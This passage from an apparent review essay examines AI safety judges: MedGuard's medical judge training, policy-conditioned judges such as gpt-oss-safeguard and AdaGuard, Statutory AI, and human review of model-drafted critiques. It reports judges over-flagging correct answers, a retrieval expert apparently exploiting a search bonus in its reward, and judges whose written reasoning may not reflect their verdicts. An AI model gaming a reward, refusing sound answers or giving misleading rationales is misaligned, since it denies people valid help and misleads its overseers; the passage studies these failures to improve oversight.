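In one case, a patient has an LDL cholesterol (the harmful kind) of 195 mg/dL. The reply recommends a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, and cites the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel that issues guidance on preventive care. USPSTF's *Statin Use for the Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease in Adults* (2022) recommends statins for people aged 40 to 75 who have at least one risk factor and a 10% or greater chance of a heart attack or similar event within ten years. But it excludes anyone with LDL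 above 190 mg/dL. These people are already at very high risk, and the panel refers them to other organisations' guidelines.

The reply relies on a guideline that doesn't cover this patient, although the patient may well need a statin. A judge relying on general knowledge would probably miss the error, because a statin is an obvious treatment for high cholesterol. To catch it, the judge has to find the guideline, check whom it excludes and compare that with the patient's result. If the result were 185 mg/dL, the LDL exclusion wouldn't apply and the citation might be fine.

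In the other case, a blood test report lists creatine kinase (CK), an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle, as 39.00 units per litre, and lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), which many damaged tissues release, as 204.50. The reply gives 204.50 as the CK result. Searching the report for that number wouldn't expose the mistake, because 204.50 is there as the LDH result. The judge has to read the image, match each value to its test and compare those pairs with the reply, which takes almost no medical knowledge.

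The two checks have little in common, and other cases need different checks. To find a wrong MELD score, which measures the severity of liver disease, a judge has to pick out the right patient values, choose the right formula and redo the arithmetic. A training example that contains only "unsafe" and a sentence of explanation may not teach any of these steps, which is the main argument for training on the checks separately.

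### One teacher for verdicts and six for the checks

Li and colleagues first trained a teacher model on their full collection of medical cases. It learned to give a verdict and a reason under all three standards. They then trained six experts, each on one kind of check, with an output format suited to that check.

| Expert | What it learns to do | Source of its training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Choose the rule that applies and explain how the case meets or breaks it | Medical guidelines, and confident verdicts from other expert models |
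| Calculation | Choose a formula, extract values, convert units and compute, or refuse if data are missing | Qwen3.8-Max, a large general model, wrote and checked all 18,000 |
| Image-supported claims | Decide whether an image or record supports a claim | Existing medical question sets, plus answers with planted errors |
| Evidence retrieval | Search for sources, weigh them and answer | Searches by a model, which another model checked |
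| Locating the fault | Name the faulty sentence, or the gap where a warning belongs | Public sets of marked errors, plus synthetic errors that three model families checked |
| Reading entities | Extract test names, values, units and normal ranges from reports | Majority vote of three Qwen vision models, plus page descriptions from Gemini 3.1 Pro |

The CK case needs the entity reader, and the statin case needs evidence retrieval and rules.

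Li and colleagues audited 1,339 faulty texts for the expert that locates faults and found 82.3% of the errors in the final third. A model could have done well by always pointing near the end, so they added training examples with errors elsewhere. They trained the calculation expert in five rounds. After each round, Qwen3.8-Max sorted the expert's mistakes by type, and the next round included more examples of the common types. The 4B version's F1 rose from 70.7 to 80.6, gaining 4.4 points in the first round and 0.5 in the last.

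The retrieval expert may also have learned a shortcut. It earned 1.1 points for a correct answer and another 0.1 for searching at least once, whatever the search found. The untrained 4B model searched on only 5.5% of the questions in MedHallu, a test of whether medical answers contain false claims. All the trained versions searched on every question, though usually only once. Accuracy also rose, so the searches were probably useful, but the reward did not directly favour reading the results carefully.

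### Pairs that differ in one error

Much of the training data comes in pairs. To make a pair about drug interactions, Li and colleagues took a patient who already uses one drug and picked two candidate drugs for a new complaint, only one of which has a recorded interaction with the existing drug. A language model then wrote a single consultation for both candidates, so the judge can't infer the label from the tone or length of the patient's story. The researchers made 10,000 such pairs, and another 805 in which one candidate conflicts with the patient's medical condition.

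The two halves become separate examples, each with its own label, so the judge has to identify what is wrong with a drug without an alternative to compare it with. The labels for interactions come from drug records, not from the model that wrote the consultation. Both minor and major interactions count as unsafe, which is stricter than many doctors would be.

Li and colleagues also needed written reasons for some of these examples. Unlike SAFETY-J's critique writers, the model that wrote them judged each case without seeing the label. The researchers kept a reason only if the model's verdict matched the label and its supporting quotation appeared word for word in the consultation. Both halves of a pair had to pass, and 648 of the 726 training pairs about medical conditions did. This procedure makes it less likely that a reason was invented to defend a label, but it also removes cases that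 the model finds hard.

### Combining the teachers in one model

Running seven models on every reply would be slow and expensive, so Li and colleagues trained a single student model to do the work of all seven. In the first stage, the 27B teachers wrote answers to the training questions, and the student learned to reproduce them. Each question went to one teacher, with risk cases going to the main teacher, calculations to the calculation expert, and so on.

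Imitation alone leaves a gap. During training the student always continues text that a better model wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, mistakes included. The second stage deals with this through a method from Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, short for multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The student writes its own answer, and the relevant teacher scores every token, meaning every word or piece of a word. The score for token u, given the preceding text h, is

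A = log q(u | h) − log π(u | h)

where q is the teacher's probability for that token and π is the student's. If the score is positive, training makes the token more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.

Suppose the student calls the eight-gram paracetamol reply "safe". It gave that word a probability of 60%, but the teacher gives it 20%. The score is log(0.2/0.6), or about −1.1, which makes the student less likely to say "safe" there. Every token of the explanation is also scored, so training can reward the verdict while penalising the point where the explanation goes wrong. The reinforcement learning described earlier gives one reward for a whole answer, which is much less informative. However, this formula doesn't use correct labels, so if the teacher is confidently wrong about a drug, the student learns the same mistake.

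Ma and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. Their student model gained 94% as much as the specialised teachers had, while a model trained by reinforcement learning on all three subjects at once gained 88% as much. Li and colleagues don't publish benchmark scores for MedGuard's main teacher, so how much MedGuard inherits from it is unknown.

Two other ways of combining skills produced judges that scored below the untrained model's 76.3 on the benchmark. Averaging the weights of seven expert models gave a 4B judge that scored 73.5. Continuing from the first stage with ordinary reinforcement learning gave 68.8, because the judge drifted towards labelling everything safe, and its F1 on drug interactions fell to 14.6.

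Sending each question to the right teacher doesn't guarantee that all the skills carry over. *Open-MOPD* (2026), a controlled study of the method, attributes some of the uneven transfer to subjects with longer outputs taking up more of the training. MedGuard's training averages the scores within each answer, which should reduce this problem, but some skills still improved while others got worse. In the second stage, the 4B student's calculation score rose from 77.0 to 83.0, while its score for reading entities fell from 70.8 to 68.9. At 27B, the student got slightly worse at locating faults.

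### Results on MedGuardBench

Li and colleagues released a test set, MedGuardBench, which they adapted from earlier medical benchmarks. It has 14,588 examples in 11 subsets and consists entirely of pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. The table gives the mean F1 over the 11 subsets at each step of training.

| Training | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3.5) | 76.3 | 73.8 | 78.7 |
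| Ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed data | 79.8 | 80.7 | 82.3 |
| Teacher demonstrations, without the experts' data | 79.9 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Teacher demonstrations, with the experts' data | 81.7 | 81.8 | 84.7 |
| Demonstrations, then feedback on the student's own outputs | 82.3 | 82.4 | 87.4 |

For the small models, ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. At 9B it added 6.9 points, and the full procedure added only 1.7 more, so a team that wants a small judge might reasonably skip the second stage. At 27B the full procedure beat ordinary fine-tuning by 5.1 points.

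The 27B judge had the highest mean of any model tested, 2.6 points above the best outside model, Claude Fable 5, which scored 84.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80.3. The lead isn't large, and a newer general model could erase it. The stronger case for MedGuard may be that a 4B model came close to these systems at a fraction of their size. On one compliance subset, the trained models and some of the baselines were tested on different examples, so their scores there are only roughly comparable.

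General safety judges did far worse than MedGuard. On the eight subsets without images, Llama Guard 3 scored 53.8, the 8B version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 54.5 and gpt-oss-safeguard 64.8, compared with 80.4 for the 4B MedGuard. Random guessing would score about 50. Specialising clearly matters here, but a capable language model with the right instructions closes most of the gap without specialised training, as the untrained 4B Qwen model scored 74.5.

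The mean scores obscure a serious weakness. The 27B MedGuard scored 59.1 on drug interactions and 63.1 on drugs that conflict with a patient's condition, while Claude Fable 5 scored 57.2 and 66.7. These two subsets contain a third of all the examples but make up only two elevenths of the mean. Li and colleagues built over 17,000 training examples for these two tasks, which raised the 27B model's interaction score by less than ten points. Whether two particular drugs interact is a fact to look up, and a model without access to the records may not know it. An operator who wants to catch dangerous prescriptions would probably do better to connect the judge to a drug database.

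Removing all the experts' data from the first stage cost 1.8 points at 4B, 0.9 at 9B and 3.4 at 27B. Li and colleagues also removed one expert's data at a time from the 4B model:

| Data removed | Mean F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | |
| Image-supported claims | 80.0 | −1.7 |
| Rules | 80.5 | −1.2 |
| Reading entities | 80.9 | −0.8 |
| Calculation | 81.2 | −0.5 |
| Evidence retrieval | 81.2 | −0.5 |
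| Locating the fault | 81.2 | −0.5 |

The losses from removing each set separately add up to 5.2 points, but removing all six together lowered the result by only 1.8, so the experts' contributions can't be independent. The table has no error margins, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The table supports the claim that training on the checks helps overall, but it is weak evidence for ranking them.

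A further test suggests that the training carries over to other material. Li and colleagues adapted 2,810 chains of medical reasoning from another group's benchmark, half of them with planted errors. The 4B judge scored 82.0, up from 67.6 before training, and the 9B judge scored 85.1, up from 66.1. Part of the 9B gain came from the untrained model giving invalid answers a fifth of the time. The 27B judge scored 84.4, no better than the 9B, and on questions about research papers it scored 12 points lower than before training.

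### What doctors checked and what models checked

MedGuardBench's labels come from the earlier benchmarks and from the way Li and colleagues made the pairs, not from doctors labelling it from scratch. For many pairs, they took a list of requirements for a good answer, then produced one response that met them all and another that broke exactly one. Models helped to check that the intended fault was present, that the facts were correct and that the other requirements were still met.

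Licensed physicians then reviewed 500 random examples from each area. They found the safe or unsafe label correct in 98.6% of examples for medical safety, 96.0% for compliance and 99.2% for ethics. This is good evidence for the labels, especially in ethics, where the sample covered nearly all of the 532 examples. The evidence would be stronger if Li and colleagues had reported how many physicians took part, how often they agreed with each other and whether they saw the existing label before deciding, since people who see a label first are more likely to accept it.

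With a 4% error rate in the compliance labels, a perfect judge would score about 96. The 27B MedGuard averaged 96.5 on the three compliance subsets. Its remaining errors there are hard to tell apart from label errors, so the benchmark can show little further improvement on compliance.

The physicians reviewed the labels but not the reasons. Li and colleagues state that their model-assisted checks don't amount to physicians validating every generated reason. They had three language models score the rule expert's explanations, with instructions not to consider whether the verdict was right.

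Qwen3.8-Max had the most control over the calculation examples. It matched patients to formulas, wrote the questions and their worked solutions, checked every step and classified the student's errors. Any mistake it made consistently could have gone unnoticed, which is also true of the Qwen model that marked SAFETY-J's critiques.

### When missing information counts as unsafe

In MedGuard, Li and colleagues define a response as safe if the context supports judging it safe under the given scope, and as unsafe otherwise. There is no separate verdict for uncertain cases, so "unsafe" covers both responses with a known fault and those whose safety is in doubt because important information is missing or contradictory.

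If a chatbot recommends penicillin and nobody has asked about allergies, someone should ask before the patient takes it. Treating the reply as safe until someone finds an allergy would put the risk on the patient.

But under this rule, a flag is a false positive only if the context shows that the reply is safe. Suppose the patient turns out to have no allergy, so the penicillin would have done no harm. Flagging the reply would ordinarily be called a false alarm, but by MedGuard's definition it was a true positive, because the judge didn't have the information needed to call the reply safe.

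The definition of "unsafe" can greatly change the reported error rates. Suppose that of 1,000 replies, 10 would harm someone, 90 are harmless but lack some important fact about the patient, and 900 are demonstrably safe. A judge flags the first 100 and mistakenly flags 9 of the other 900. By MedGuard's definition, its precision is 100/109, or 92%, and its false-positive rate is 1%. If only harmful replies count as unsafe, the same 109 flags have a precision of 9% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Both calculations are correct, but a hospital that read the first figures and assumed that only harmful replies counted as unsafe would greatly underestimate how many harmless replies its reviewers would have to check.

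The two kinds of "unsafe" also call for different action. A reply with the wrong dose needs correcting, while a reply that ignores a possible allergy may only need a follow-up question. MedGuard's reason is supposed to identify the fault or the unresolved concern, so an operator could use it to tell the cases apart. A third verdict would separate them more reliably, because software wouldn't have to interpret a paragraph of text.

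A judge can also lack information because it didn't look for it, which is much harder to defend. Li and colleagues found this in models they hadn't trained. The 4B Qwen model had a search tool but didn't use it, then rejected a correct statement about nerve cells because "no supporting evidence" had been retrieved. Baichuan-M2, a medical model, never searched, and it flagged 271 of the 353 correct answers in MedHallu, a false-positive rate of 77%. These count as false positives because the test labels answers by whether they are correct, regardless of what the judge knew.

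Training the retrieval expert greatly reduced these false alarms but led it to miss many false answers. The 4B expert's published accuracy of 67.0% and F1 of 56.3% imply that it flagged only about 9% of the correct answers and only about 43% of the false ones. For the 27B expert, the figures are about 2% and 53%. An expert seems to accept answers too readily once it finds a relevant source.

MedGuardBench can't show how often MedGuard flags replies for missing information, because most of the benchmark's unsafe responses contain a definite fault. The closest test uses 800 medical calculations, half of which lack the data needed for a reliable result. The 4B judge was right 83.0% of the time and the 27B judge 77.3%, so the 27B judge, though the best overall, was worse at recognising when data is missing.

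### A cheaper route

Few hospitals or companies could repeat all this. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose adapting a general judge with a few hundred examples. To build the general judge, they had a panel of large models judge pairs of chatbot answers, discuss their disagreements and settle on a verdict. They kept about 8,500 discussions whose verdicts matched those people had given, and trained a 14B Qwen model to write such discussions by itself. They then improved its verdicts with reinforcement learning.

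To adapt this judge to a new field, a developer collects 200 to 500 examples labelled by people and has the panel discuss them. The developer discards the ones that the panel gets wrong and trains a small set of added weights on the rest. This last step takes about five minutes on eight high-end processors, against roughly a day to train the general judge. Accuracy rose on all four of the benchmarks that Qian and colleagues tried:

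| Benchmark | Before adapting | After adapting |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 74.5% | 77.9% |
| RewardBench | 91.3% | 93.3% |
| RM-Bench | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| PPE | 45.6% | 46.7% |

Even 200 examples helped, and going beyond 500 brought little more.

None of this shows that the method would produce a good medical judge. The benchmarks test whether a judge can pick the better of two answers, but the better answer can still be dangerous. For example, a reply allowing eight grams of paracetamol is better than one allowing twelve, but both are unsafe. The "fields" were the benchmarks themselves, which mostly cover general knowledge, reasoning, coding and chat. In some of the adaptation data, a model rather than a person wrote the wrong answers.

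The method probably suits cases in which the general judge already has the relevant knowledge and only needs to learn how strict to be. A clinic could label 300 replies by its own rules for when a chatbot must refer someone to a doctor, and a capable model might learn the standard quickly. Drug interactions are different, because a panel without the knowledge that two drugs interact gets the example wrong. The example is then discarded, so the adapted judge never learns from it. MedGuard's developers had thousands of such examples and still got an F1 of about 60.

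## Judging by rules supplied with the case

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much paracetamol would poison an adult, and the chatbot gives the correct figure. On a hospital's internal system, a nurse may need that figure to decide whether a patient requires treatment. On a public website, the anonymous person asking may be thinking of suicide. The two operators could reasonably write opposite rules:

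- **Hospital:** Staff who have signed in may receive toxic doses. If a message suggests that the user has taken or plans to take an overdose, withhold the figure and give emergency contacts.
- **Public website:** Never state a toxic dose. Direct anyone worried about an overdose to emergency help. A user's claim to be a health professional changes nothing.

| Who asks | Policy | Correct verdict on the same answer |
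|---|---|---|
| Signed-in nurse, about a patient | Hospital | Safe |
| Signed-in nurse who has taken the tablets herself | Hospital | Unsafe |
| Anonymous user | Public website | Unsafe |
| Anonymous user who claims to be a nurse | Public website | Unsafe |

A judge that applies one standard fixed in training and receives only the question and the answer must give the same verdict on identical exchanges with the nurse and the anonymous user, so it will be wrong on one of the two systems. A policy-conditioned judge receives the operator's policy with each case, and can in principle get both right if its input also identifies who has signed in.

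Judges trained on a standard list of harms do badly on rules outside that list. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested one such judge, Qwen3Guard, on records of AI agents at work, with policies of 1 to 100 rules. Qwen3Guard caught only 26% to 27% of the violations.

A policy-conditioned judge is meant to let its operators handle a changed law or company rule by rewriting the policy text instead of training a new model. A gaming forum could write a policy on posts about cheating and use it the same day. OpenAI often releases a model under strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks, which is faster than retraining a classifier.

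### How OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI made the two gpt-oss-safeguard judges by further training its open gpt-oss models to reason from a supplied policy to a label. It describes the method in more detail for Safety Reasoner, the internal tool they are modelled on. OpenAI had that model label text under written policies and rewarded it when its judgment matched a human expert's. OpenAI doesn't disclose how many policies the training covered or what they were about, so an operator can't tell how far a new policy differs from them.

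OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) includes a test in which the judge received several policies at once and had to label each text correctly under all of them. The larger judge did this for 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the model it was made from, so the training clearly helped. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2% and gpt-5-thinking 43.2%. The scores are low partly because the scoring is strict. With five policies and independent errors, a judge that was right 86% of the time on each policy would get all five right only 47% of the time.

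OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. The delay from reasoning may be easier to fix. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) compresses policy reasoning into internal steps, much as CoLaGuard does, and its judge ran about 11 times faster than a comparable model that reasons in words.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy include definitions, criteria and borderline examples, and state clearly which rule takes precedence in a conflict. It warns against words such as "usually". Early tests suggested that 400 to 600 tokens was the best length, although the judge could handle about 10,000. A hospital would probably have to shorten its full medicines policy, and might drop an exception in doing so.

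### From a new text to a new verdict

The argument that a new text is enough has four premises:

1. The policy covers the case.
2. The judge reads the policy correctly.
3. The judge lets the policy override what it learned in training.
4. The verdict follows from the policy as the judge has read it.

**Coverage** can fail because a rule is missing or too vague. In *MENTOR*, Shan, Shen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user asking about "coordinating pricing to ensure market stability". A rule to promote fair competition may not catch this, but a specific rule against price-fixing between competitors would. Some judges may label a risk safe if the active policy doesn't mention it, as *SingGuard* (2026) notes of the Ant Group judge it describes. If the public website's policy covered only medicines, such a judge could pass an answer giving the toxic dose of a garden chemical.

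Rules are harder to apply when they interact. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,000 conversations with three policies of about 20 rules each. The judge had to name every rule that the conversation broke and no others. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models tested, did so in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone. Its score fell to 35.3% when some rules contained exceptions or extra conditions, and to 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts that were new to the model. A judge can miss one rule and still correctly call the conversation unsafe, so these figures understate accuracy on a simple safe-or-unsafe verdict.

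The layout of the policy can also affect a judge's verdicts. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, moved exceptions from the middle of a policy to a separate section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the same meaning. The move still changed up to 9.1% of a judge's verdicts, on top of the changes from rerunning the same prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model they tested, changed no more verdicts after the move than on a rerun, so better models may largely avoid this problem. A hospital with a smaller judge should test whether the overdose exception works wherever it appears in the policy.

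### Whether the policy overrides the judge's training

The third premise is the hardest to test, because most policies match what a model already treats as unsafe. For *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote policies that differed from it. They tested ten general models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three specialised judges: Llama Guard 4, Nemotron Safety Guard and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard. Their original policy named five kinds of harm, such as self-harm and misinformation, but allowed neutral information about most of them.

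| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the policy | Accuracy changed by no more than about two points |
| Allow all mentions of self-harm and forbid all sexual content, or forbid any mention of the five harms | On multilingual requests, judges changed about 5% of verdicts when they should have changed over 15% |
| Forbid only ball sports, and judge texts about sports and other harmless subjects | Most judges scored above 95% |
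| Keep the ball-sports policy, but judge requests that include real harms | Most judges correctly passed everything, but the Claude models, Tiny Aya and Nemotron were wrong on over 15% |
| Replace "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", without mentioning safety | Judges changed more than twice as many verdicts when the policy changed |

The first result means that a high score on an ordinary benchmark doesn't show that a judge used the policy, because the judge may score equally well without the policy. The ball-sports test shows that most of these models can follow an unfamiliar rule, so the trouble seems to arise when a rule conflicts with what they have learned about safety.

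The altered policies reduced accuracy more when judges assessed user requests than when they assessed chatbot responses. On multilingual user requests, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) fell from 67.2% to 57.5% with one altered policy and 54.1% with the other. On chatbot responses, the change ranged from a gain of 2.0 points to a loss of 5.0 across three test sets. The results for responses are the relevant ones for safety judges that check outputs, and they are much less alarming than the headline result.

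The experiment with neutral labels supports, but not conclusively, the idea that the word "unsafe" triggers learned habits. The neutral prompt also stated the correct label for each topic directly, while the original made the judge work out a level of severity first, so some of the improvement may come from clearer instructions. Some of the extra changes were also wrong. Accuracy under the altered policies improved in eight of ten comparisons, but in one it fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, about the same as guessing.

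Alloula and colleagues also told the judges not to explain their answers and capped the output at 512 tokens, whereas OpenAI recommends asking gpt-oss-safeguard for a short rationale and leaving plenty of room for reasoning. This could matter a lot, because reasoning before answering greatly helped a general Qwen model with new shopping rules in the Alibaba test. Alloula and colleagues' results are therefore best read as evidence about quick verdicts.

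Weng and colleagues found much more flexibility. When they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks, their five judges changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts. All but one of the 516 changes were from unsafe to safe, as they should have been. The rates would be lower on ordinary material, because the researchers deliberately included many borderline cases, but the judges were evidently responding to the policy.

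The two studies can both be right. A lenient policy requires a judge to tolerate more of what it already classifies as risky, whereas a policy that allows all mentions of self-harm requires it to ignore a risk altogether. The hospital's rule on toxic doses is closer to the second kind. It also differs from SAFETY-J's test with supplied rules, where the rule mainly added information the judge lacked.

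Judges seem to use supplied facts more readily than supplied rules, at least when the facts are new to them. Alloula and colleagues gave judges explanations of recent slang and events, which raised F1 by an average of 0.06 on English requests written to require those explanations. Similar notes on regional terms did not consistently help on the multilingual set, probably because most of the models had already learned the terms. Irrelevant notes did little harm. A judge might therefore take into account that the user is a signed-in nurse but still not apply a rule that nurses may be told toxic doses.

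### Whether safety training makes judges rigid

Alloula and colleagues suspect that specialised training makes it harder to change what a judge treats as unsafe. Llama Guard and Nemotron did worse than the other judges on the ball-sports texts, which fits this. But general models from the Claude family also had trouble ignoring real harms under the sports policy, and gpt-oss-safeguard isn't among the judges named as failing either test. The comparison can't isolate the effect of safety training because it includes only three specialised judges, which differ in size and underlying model.

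AdaGuard offers a more direct comparison, because Feng and colleagues built it by retraining Qwen3Guard. In some training examples they kept the agent's actions the same but changed the policy, and in others they did the reverse. Retraining raised the 4B model's accuracy from 59.0% to 89.3% on their own test set and from 51.6% to 71.8% on DynaBench, an outside test set. The smaller gain on DynaBench is probably the better guide to performance on new policies. DynaGuard, a rival 8B judge, scored 80.1% on DynaBench.

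Whether a judge was trained on varied rules therefore seems to matter more than whether it had safety training at all. SingGuard's developers likewise relabelled the same content under different policies, and accuracy on changed rules rose from 65% for the untrained model to 74%, which still left about one verdict in four wrong. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which studies judges of images, found that training needed pairs of closely matched cases, one that the policy allows and one that it forbids. For the hospital, a useful pair would be the nurse asking about a patient and the same nurse asking about herself.

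### When the verdict doesn't follow

A judge given the right policy can still base its verdict on a first impression. The SingGuard paper warns that once a model has written "safe" or "unsafe", its later reasoning may only defend that word. In the hospital case, a judge might see a toxic dose, write "unsafe", and then misapply the overdose exception to justify the verdict. SingGuard can revise its opening verdict after reasoning. To encourage this, its developers rewarded the final answer during reinforcement learning but excluded the opening word from the update, so that training didn't push the two to match.

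A judge's written reasoning, like any critique, may not show what decided the verdict. OpenAI cautions that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning may include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy it was given. Feng and colleagues rewarded AdaGuard for naming the right rules, but their reward didn't check whether its explanation was true. An operator can test whether a cited rule affected the verdict by removing or reversing the rule and running the case again.

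### Rules taken from legislation

Operators don't always have to write the rules themselves. Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026), in *Statutory AI*, used 14 articles of the French Penal Code, translated into English and grouped under five themes: discrimination, disclosure of confidential information, violence, fraud and abuse of vulnerable people. They tested three chatbot models on 1,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, in four steps:

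1. Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned the prompt to one or more themes.
2. The model being tested answered the prompt without seeing any law.
3. The same model received the articles for those themes and critiqued its answer. The instruction asked whether the answer could lead to a violation, "even minimally", and told the model to cite the relevant articles.
4. It then rewrote the answer to remove anything harmful or unlawful, while staying polite and empathetic.

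For comparison, the researchers ran Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model critiques and revises its answers against broader written principles. Constitutional AI used four rounds of revision, while Statutory AI used one. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged how many answers were harmful.

| Model answering | Judge | First answer | After Constitutional AI | After Statutory AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
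| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.3% | 19.2% | 9.4% |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-5 | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.1% | 42.8% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | GPT-5 | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 19.2% | 6.8% |

Both judges preferred Statutory AI for all three models, but they disagreed about how much harm remained. Gemini found more in every comparison, including in its own answers. On Mistral's first answers the gap was 13.5 percentage points, so the judges must have disagreed on at least 135 of the 1,000. Delage and colleagues report that Gemini tended to reward answers that explained the law, while GPT-5 focused on whether the harmful content was gone. A judge that rewards legal explanation could favour Statutory AI for its citations alone, but this is unlikely to explain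 the whole result because GPT-5 also preferred it.

The contribution of the law itself is less clear. The rewriting instruction also banned anything unethical, even in fiction, which goes well beyond the 14 articles. Delage and colleagues leave open whether the theme names would have worked as well as the full articles, although their early evidence favours the articles, especially for weaker models. They also excluded prompts that fitted none of the five themes, so they tested only cases for which they had a law to supply.

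### Agreement with a rule and compliance with the law

The judges in this experiment scored harmfulness, not legality. Even if they had compared each answer with the supplied articles, a "safe" verdict would have meant only that the answer agreed with those articles. Whether conduct is legal also depends on which country's law applies, on other legal provisions, on how courts have interpreted the law, and on what can be proved about the facts and the person's intent.

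For the confidentiality theme, Delage and colleagues supplied only Article 226-13, which punishes people who disclose secrets entrusted to them through their work. The next article, 226-14, lifts that ban where the law requires or permits disclosure, as when a doctor reports the abuse of a child. A judge given only the first article could read it faultlessly and still get the law wrong by flagging correct advice to make such a report.

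The critique prompt also used a lower standard than a court would, because it covered any answer that could "even minimally" lead to a violation. Such an answer may break no law itself, so a flag doesn't mean that anyone has committed an offence. MedGuard's rule expert learns to choose which rule applies to a case, but a lawyer would still have to check that the selected rules are current and complete, and decide whether they apply to what actually happened.

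## People correcting critiques that a model drafted

When lawyers and doctors check a safety judge's reasoning, a model has usually drafted the critique already. Developers describe whatever people do to that draft as "human review", a phrase that covers four tasks, in which reviewers catch very different faults.

### Four kinds of review

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have a cold-and-flu drink four times a day, and asks how much paracetamol to take for a bad back. The chatbot replies that one gram four times a day is fine. That is already the usual adult maximum, and the drink also contains paracetamol, so the user would exceed the limit. A model then drafts this critique: "Unsafe. The reply allows four grams a day, but the adult maximum is two." The verdict is right, but the critique gets the maximum wrong and doesn't mention the paracetamol in the drink, which is the real danger.

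| Job | What the reviewer does | What happens to this draft |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Keeps or discards each draft whole | It passes a check of format and label. A reviewer who checks facts discards it, and the judge learns nothing from the case |
| Correcting | Edits the faulty parts | The reviewer changes "two" to "four" but may not notice the drink |
| Writing from scratch | Reads the exchange and writes a critique without a draft | The writer finds the danger if they know what the drink contains |
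| Adjudicating | Decides between raters who disagree | The danger comes up if one rater noticed it. If both missed it, they may agree and leave nothing to settle |

Correcting this critique could lead the reviewer to introduce a wrong verdict. Once the reviewer has fixed the false maximum, the critique contains no reason for its "unsafe" verdict, and the natural next step is to change the verdict to "safe".

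SAFETY-J's developers describe filtering out about 3% of the drafts but do not describe correcting any. In *IdeaAnchor* (2026), a project that trains models to propose research ideas, two researchers separately checked what an automated system had extracted from each of 924 papers, removed errors and rewrote unclear criteria. They discussed their disagreements, and a senior researcher settled those that remained.

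### The case for drafting by machine

The main reason to have a model draft critiques is to save money. A model can write thousands of critiques overnight, and an expert should need less time to check a paragraph than to write one. A draft may also list faults that a tired reviewer would have missed. The developer gets expert critiques for much less money if reviewers catch the model's mistakes, keep their own judgement while reading its text, and make corrections that change what the judge learns, but each of these conditions can fail.

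### Two early experiments

OpenAI ran two of the first large tests, though neither was about safety rules. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had labellers read summaries of stories and articles and list every fault they could find. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from a model, which they could adopt with a click and then edit. Some summaries contained a flaw that another labeller had planted and tried to make hard to spot. The table gives the results for those summaries.

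| | Alone | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

With the model's help, people found more real faults without adding many bad critiques. But they still missed more than half of the planted flaws, and they edited only 15.3% of the drafts they used. Across all the summaries, they listed about 50% more faults than unaided labellers. Roughly two thirds of these came from the model, so they found only about half as many on their own as unaided labellers did. The model may have found the obvious faults first, or people may have searched less hard once they had a list.

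McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied critiques of computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in review. OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT, mostly on contractors' ratings of critiques of such code. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, wrote critiques, some starting from a draft by CriticGPT.

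CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone, but it also invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints. Contractors who had its draft wrote more complete critiques than unaided contractors, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did, though still more than unaided contractors. OpenAI reports that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time. When editing its drafts, contractors often removed comments or kept them unchanged, and less often reworded them or added new ones.

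In another test, CriticGPT looked for problems in ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. This comparison favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and because a confident complaint may have persuaded some reviewers.

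Reviewers can also check code in ways that many safety judgements don't allow. McAleese and colleagues' contractors could run the program and look up the manual, and those who rated critiques had a description of the known bug, which made them agree with each other more. Some safety judgements can be checked too, such as whether a dose or the interest on a loan was added up correctly. But no test can settle whether an investment is too risky for a particular pensioner, or whether a reply to a grieving user is too blunt. The results for code are therefore probably close to a best case.

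### What a draft saves

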